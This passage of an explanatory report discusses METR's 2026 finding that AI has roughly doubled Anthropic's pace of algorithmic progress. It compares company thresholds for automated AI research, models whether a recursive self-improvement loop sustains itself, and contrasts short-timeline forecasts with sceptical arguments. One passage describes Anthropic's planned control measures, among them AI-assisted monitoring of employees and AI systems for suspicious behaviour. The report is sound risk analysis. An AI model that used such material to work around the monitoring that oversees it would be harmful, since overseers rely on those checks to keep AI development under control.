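| 10 November | It has met the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress |

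The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But outsiders can't judge the claim about where research is heading, because Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

The August statement was less frank than the private version of the same risk report, which gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that Anthropic might plausibly be above it (Brinsa 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at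 METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

METR had been more critical of Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but thought the report's evidence did not establish this. The staff survey it relied on was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it, which METR believes has since happened.

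OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set thresholds of their own. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. The "Critical" level is fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and another for AI that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

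These definitions set very different thresholds. A company at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic would have passed or come very close to Anthropic's threshold, and might well count as "substantially" accelerated by Google DeepMind's standard, but would be far below OpenAI's fivefold threshold. METR studied only Anthropic, so its work doesn't show how much AI is speeding up research at the other two companies.

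METR calls Anthropic's threshold an early warning. Passing it does not mean the company has lost control of anything. Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical development work, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems, and doing more security research and alignment testing. Its policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

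### Does a doubled pace sustain itself?

If better AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress, that pace may then rise further, stay where it is or fall back. Suppose the doubling happens in one step and AI then stops getting better at research, while staff and chips keep growing as before. If algorithmic efficiency used to double every nine months and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is 0.5, the pace will drop to about 1.5 times its old level after a year and 1.25 times after two. It drops because the company is using up the easier ideas faster than before, while the extra help from AI isn't growing.

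AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the pace at twice its old level. In this example, with λ at 0.6, AI would have to about double researchers' productivity every year. For the pace to keep rising, their productivity would have to grow even faster.

METR's result is also about a company whose staff and computing power were still expanding. METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute was still growing, and nobody has observed what would happen if it stopped.

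Tom Davidson, whose earlier estimates of the feedback loop appeared above, separates these issues in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. The reasons differ for each stage of the loop:

1. *Better AI provides more research labour.* This stage is much stronger than Davidson had thought, because a moderate rise in capability has brought a large rise in labour.
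2. *More labour provides more research.* The evidence here has changed less. AI labour has already sped progress up about twofold without a shortage of chips stopping it, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not milder ones that take effect later.
3. *More research produces better AI.* This stage looks slightly stronger, since some of the recent progress seems to have come from discoveries that were easier than expected.

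The table of productivity gains above assumed a σ of 1. If σ were 0.71, the manufacturing figure, an overall pace of 1.9 would require researchers to be ten times as productive instead of six. If σ were 0.5, no gain in their productivity would be enough, because extra labour could at most double algorithmic progress. So if METR is right about both the pace and AI's share of it, a σ of 0.5 is very hard to defend, but 0.71 remains possible.

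Davidson argues that evidence of faster progress matters even if AI labour didn't cause the speed-up. In that case, AI would have been easier to improve than it seemed, which would also strengthen the feedback loop. This argument holds only if the easy discoveries continue, since a single large one might speed up progress only temporarily.

A rough calculation suggests that the loop may still be too weak to sustain acceleration. AECI scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year. If researchers became ten times as productive over a year at that pace, their productivity grew by an average of about 8% per point, compared with the 15% that Cunningham and colleagues' model requires. If nearly all of the gain came in the second half of the year, productivity grew by about 17% per point in that half. But if chips for experiments count for half of research inputs, both figures fall by about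 half, and even the higher one is below 15%. The calculation also assumes that the AECI and Epoch's index use similar scales. Faster algorithmic progress per unit of effort would lower the 15% requirement.

### If the acceleration continues

Cotra thinks we should expect by default that better AI will keep speeding researchers up by more and more. If the acceleration compounds in this way, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra presents this calculation as naive, but also as a reason to take much shorter timelines seriously. Cotra also regards METR's assessment as the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

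The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, made the largest published revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level (third row of the table of productivity gains). They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could have only one or the other.

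All the contributors now think this will probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development down. Before METR's assessment, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
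|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Run their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

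The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data. Less than three months earlier, even the contributor with the most aggressive forecast had used a version of the full model that gave under a 4% chance of AI speeding progress up this much by November. Such a low probability suggests that something in the model is probably wrong, and discarding the runs that don't fit may not correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed.

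The forecasts in the first three rows continue recent trends without allowing for any further speed-up from automation, and they still give dates in 2027 or 2028. Showing that the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself would therefore rebut Cotra's extrapolation but not these forecasts.

### Where the optimists and sceptics part

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio attributes many recent gains to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method that trains a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. Programming and benchmarks are full of such problems. Salvaggio objects that getting better at them doesn't imply getting better at everything else a system would need to improve itself.

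Salvaggio also argues that a closed loop needs something to signal when to change direction, and cites the agents that failed to answer the two conference papers' questions. Agents that share the same training tend to converge on the same ideas, so a large group of them adds less variety than its size suggests.

METR accepts part of this. It limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the speed-up might not extend to "messy" ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities of public models are becoming harder to measure. But Salvaggio's argument about closed loops doesn't count against the speed-up METR found, because people at Anthropic still choose the goals, and research can speed up a lot before AI has to choose them itself.

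The forecasts and the objection rest on opposite assumptions about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to deciding what research is worth doing. Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's research judgement will keep improving at its recent rate. If it does, people will do less and less of the work, until their share no longer limits the pace of research. Salvaggio expects AI's judgement to lag, in which case people would still limit the pace however much code AI wrote.

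METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also foresaw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the details are among the evidence Anthropic deleted. The amount of research that AI carries out should keep growing whether Salvaggio or the forecasters are right, but the pace of progress should level off if Salvaggio is right and rise during 2027 if the forecasters are.
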